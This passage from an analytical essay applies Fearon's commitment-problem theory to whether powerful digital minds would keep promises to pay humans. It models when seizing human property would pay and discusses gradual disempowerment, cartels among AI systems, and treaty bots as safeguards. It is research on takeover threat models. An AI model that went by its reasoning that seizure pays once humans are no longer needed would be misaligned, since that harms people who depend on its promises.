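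Fearon stresses that the problem can arise even when neither side doubts the other's motives, because it comes from what the stronger side will later be able to demand. He finds a similar problem when the thing that changes hands is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Energy and computing hardware could likewise help whoever receives them to demand more. Powell (2006) argues that all the commitment problems Fearon describes share the same basic mechanism.

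The economist Daron Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, applied similar reasoning to politics within a country. Rulers might accept a reform that cost them their power if the winners would compensate them. But after the reform the winners hold the power, and the former rulers cannot make them pay. If the rulers keep their power, they cannot make a binding promise not to misuse it. A reform can therefore fail even though its gains would cover everyone's losses. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which people reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if this meant redistributing political power.

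### The largest promise that enforces itself

Suppose the stronger party receives a benefit *b* from human cooperation each period and then owes humans a payment *c*. It values the next period at *d* times the present one, where *d* is less than 1. If it ever misses a payment, humans stop cooperating for good. Paying every time is worth

(*b* − *c*) + *d*(*b* − *c*) + *d*²(*b* − *c*) + … = (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

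Missing the payment is worth *b* now and nothing afterwards. Paying is therefore in the stronger party's interest only if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to

*c* ≤ *d* × *b*.

If *b* is 100 and *d* is 0.9, the stronger party has a self-interested reason to keep a promise to pay up to 90. As human cooperation loses value, *b* falls towards zero, and so does the largest payment that self-interest would support.

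The stronger party may also gain by seizing what humans still own. If those holdings are worth *k* to it, the condition becomes *c* ≤ *db* − (1 − *d*)*k*. The table shows the largest payment the stronger party would make out of self-interest when *d* is 0.9.

| Value of human cooperation each period | Nothing to seize | Holdings worth 500 to seize |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 60 | 54 | 4 |
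| 50 | 45 | none |
| 0 | 0 | none |

In the last two rows of the right-hand column, the stronger party would gain by seizing the holdings even if it owed humans nothing.

The promise can also fail before cooperation becomes worthless if both sides know when that will happen. If the date is ten years away, the stronger party has no reason to make the last payment before then. Humans who foresee this will not cooperate in that period, so the stronger party has no reason to make the previous payment either, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the date prevents this unraveling. If cooperation has a probability *q* of still being valuable in the next period, the limit is *dqb*.

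A digital mind's speed could make its promise less reliable. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, and discounts each year of its own experience by 1%, would value a benefit one calendar year away at about 0.00004 of what the same benefit would be worth to it now. A digital mind need not be so impatient, but even a perfectly patient one would have no selfish reason to pay more than *b*. Humans also can punish a missed payment only if they survive it. Fearon points out that repeated dealings cannot sustain cooperation when cheating might permanently eliminate the other side.

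### Will humans still be needed?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons to expect *b* to fall without any plot by AI systems. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labor. If AI does this work better, organizations that keep relying on people will lose out to those that do not. States that depend on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive to their citizens, as states that depend on oil revenue tend to be.

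In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich but lose influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. Redistribution does not clearly solve the problem, because citizens who live on payments from the state depend on its goodwill at a time when it needs them less.

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people who lose their wages can still own capital. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them. Its author thinks the convincing versions of the argument depend on either AI that does not share human goals or a few humans taking power from the rest. With honest AI advisers, the leaders of a few powerful states and companies should be able to foresee their own disempowerment and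 agree to prevent it.

This is a good reply to the claim that all humans will lose control, but it should do little to reassure the farm family. The author accepts that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose labor is worth nothing, and that wealth may become highly concentrated. Income from capital also depends on someone enforcing ownership. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but people who live entirely on investments would have no income if they lost them.

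Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the decline in human power but none that slows it. He expects people to organize and fight back, perhaps because of what they think AI is about to do. That makes a quiet decline less likely, but Fearon's model suggests that if a side expects to weaken, its resistance could lead to a very destructive conflict. Humans would do better to use their remaining bargaining power to obtain safeguards.

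### Advance payments, guarantors and constitutions

The simplest safeguard is payment in advance. This works well while courts protect the money, but a taker that later controls the courts can take it back. The parties could reduce the risk by transferring resources in small lots, with each lot paid for before the next is handed over. Fearon notes that the problem of strategic territory arises only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a jump in military strength. Small lots limit what humans can lose through one missed payment, but once humans have handed over the last lot, everything they have received is exposed to seizure.

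An escrow agent could hold the payment, or a third party could guarantee it. The guarantor would have to be strong enough to resist the taker, and humans would then have to trust the guarantor. A human bank could not protect a trust fund from an authority that controlled the bank's computers and the police.

Constitutions sometimes bind rulers who have no one above them. Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied England after the revolution of 1688. Stuart kings had forced people to lend them money and often failed to repay on time. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation, and kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. Lenders came to trust the government much more, and its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Some economic historians doubt that the new constitution explains as much as North and Weingast thought.

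Even if they are right, the new rules held because other people had power. Parliament had helped to remove two kings within 50 years, and the Crown needed money from Parliament every year, so *b* in the condition stayed high. A constitution that guaranteed humans a share of future wealth would lack this support if digital minds needed nothing from humans and humans could not remove them.

### Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock

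The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) shows that a legal promise may give little protection when the stronger party's own institutions interpret it. In the Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867, the United States promised the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache that no part of their shared reservation could be ceded unless three-fourths of the adult men signed. Federal commissioners obtained an agreement in 1892, but members of the tribes said that interpreters had misled them and that too few men had signed. Congress enacted a modified version in 1900, which opened more than two million acres to settlers in return for about $2 million, and the Court upheld it.

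Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the transfer and lost. The Court held that Congress had full power over tribal property and could break a treaty by passing a law. It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and refused to look into the alleged fraud or the price. It called the transaction "a mere change in the form of investment", reasoning that could make almost any compensated taking seem harmless to the owner.

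In the Black Hills case of 1980, the Supreme Court refused to let a presumption that Congress had acted in good faith defeat the Sioux claim for payment. Congress could still break treaties, but it might have to pay for the land it took. The stronger party's courts can therefore become fairer even if the weaker party doesn't gain the power to compel them, although here it took 77 years.

### Rivals and shared property law

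If power remained divided among many groups of digital minds, no single group could take everything, and some might defend human property to stop a rival from growing stronger. A group that robbed humans would also give its other partners a reason to distrust it. But rivals could agree to divide human holdings. Bostrom and Shulman warn that AI may make it easier to form cartels. They also think a race to expand in space could give one side overwhelming military dominance, and that side could then easily coerce the others.

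A related proposal is to make digital minds depend on the same property law as humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and advanced AI systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, regardless of what the other side does. They argue that a right not to be needlessly harmed would change little. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, so that the two sides can make many small trades and either would lose future gains by attacking. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, a peace based on one costly promise would be fragile, because the slightest change in the balance of power could end it.

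An online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* adds that AI systems with legal titles would have a strong interest in a stable legal system. But a legal system can be stable for some owners and not for others. American law protected settlers' titles on the Kiowa reservation but not the tribes' claim to the same land. Digital minds could likewise protect one another's property rights and not those of humans, unless taking human property would make their own rights less secure.

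The argument from trade also weakens as *b* falls. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, so humans might always have something to sell. But if a human's work is worth 1 a day to digital minds, and the land and energy the human uses would be worth 50, the minds would gain more by taking those resources than by trading.

### Treaty bots

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that engineers could build AI systems, which they call treaty bots, to enforce an agreement permanently. For many purposes, the bots would have to be at least as intelligent as humans. If they valued the agreement for its own sake, they would keep enforcing it after humans had nothing left to offer. To protect a share of resources, they would also need power, such as control over part of the energy supply or security forces.

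Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways for parties that distrust each other to come to trust a treaty bot. They could build it together so that both understand how it works, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't detect. Or the less sophisticated side could design the bot, and the more sophisticated side could inspect and accept it. This protects the weaker side from hidden features, but only if it can design a capable enough bot. If humans waited until digital minds were far ahead of them, they might be unable either to detect hidden flaws or to design such a bot.

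*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. The bots' power would also have to grow with the economy, since a force that could protect humans today might be useless against a civilization a million times larger. Fearon's theory helps explain why digital minds might accept such limits. In his theory, a rising side can gain by restricting its own future strength if this persuades the other side not to attack.

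### Paying without needing to

The condition *c* ≤ *db* assumes that the stronger party cares only about its own gains, but many agents also care about keeping promises or about those who depend on them. Suppose that, for moral reasons, the stronger party counts each period in which it withholds the payment as a loss of *m*. It will then pay whenever *c* ≤ *db* + *m*. When human cooperation is worth nothing, it will still pay if *c* ≤ *m*. If *c* is 0.01% of its resources, even a weak moral motive might be enough.

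A small cost also makes the motive easier to sustain under competition, because a group that gave up 0.01% of its wealth every year would be only about 1% poorer after a century than a rival that gave nothing. This is probably the best reason to think humans could rely on a much stronger party.

Keeping the promise may not seem a small sacrifice to a strict utilitarian, however. If all resources could support 10²⁰ happy minds, the human share could support 10¹⁶ of them. A mind that cared only about total welfare might break the promise to support them, so its motive for keeping the promise has to include loyalty to the agreement or special concern for humans. The sacrifice would also be much larger until the digital economy had expanded into space. The motive can disappear if digital minds modify themselves or create successors who lack it. Humans have good reason to help shape the motives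 of digital minds, but they cannot check centuries in advance that those motives will last.

### Taking now on an uncertain promise

The farm family would lose its land on the day of the taking but might never be paid. Suppose full compensation is $10 million and there is a 60% chance that the authority will pay it. On Bazargan-Forward's view, the prospect of payment would count in favor of the taking only 60% as much as certain payment would. The authority could not claim to satisfy premise 4, because payment would be only probable.

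The authority might offer more to make up for the risk that it won't pay. A promise of about $16.7 million would be worth $10 million on average. But if the family's total wealth is $12.5 million, including the farm, and they value wealth by its logarithm, they would need a promise of about $34 million to accept that risk. If the authority failed to pay, the family would still have lost the farm for nothing. The larger the promised payment, the more the authority would gain by breaking its promise.

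An authority that is free to pay should decide to do so and set the money aside before it takes the property. It cannot treat its own possible refusal as bad luck, like a storm that might destroy the money. If it sincerely intends to pay but cannot bind its successors, there is a real risk that they won't pay, and the authority should count that risk against the taking.

An uncertain promise to pay is less of an obstacle if stored minds face deletion, since a backpacker in danger may enter the cabin even if she can't pay. But where full compensation is supposed to help justify the taking, a promise that nobody can enforce isn't enough. The authority should then either pay first or lease the power for a short term, with the family keeping control of the switch and the lease ending if the authority misses a payment.
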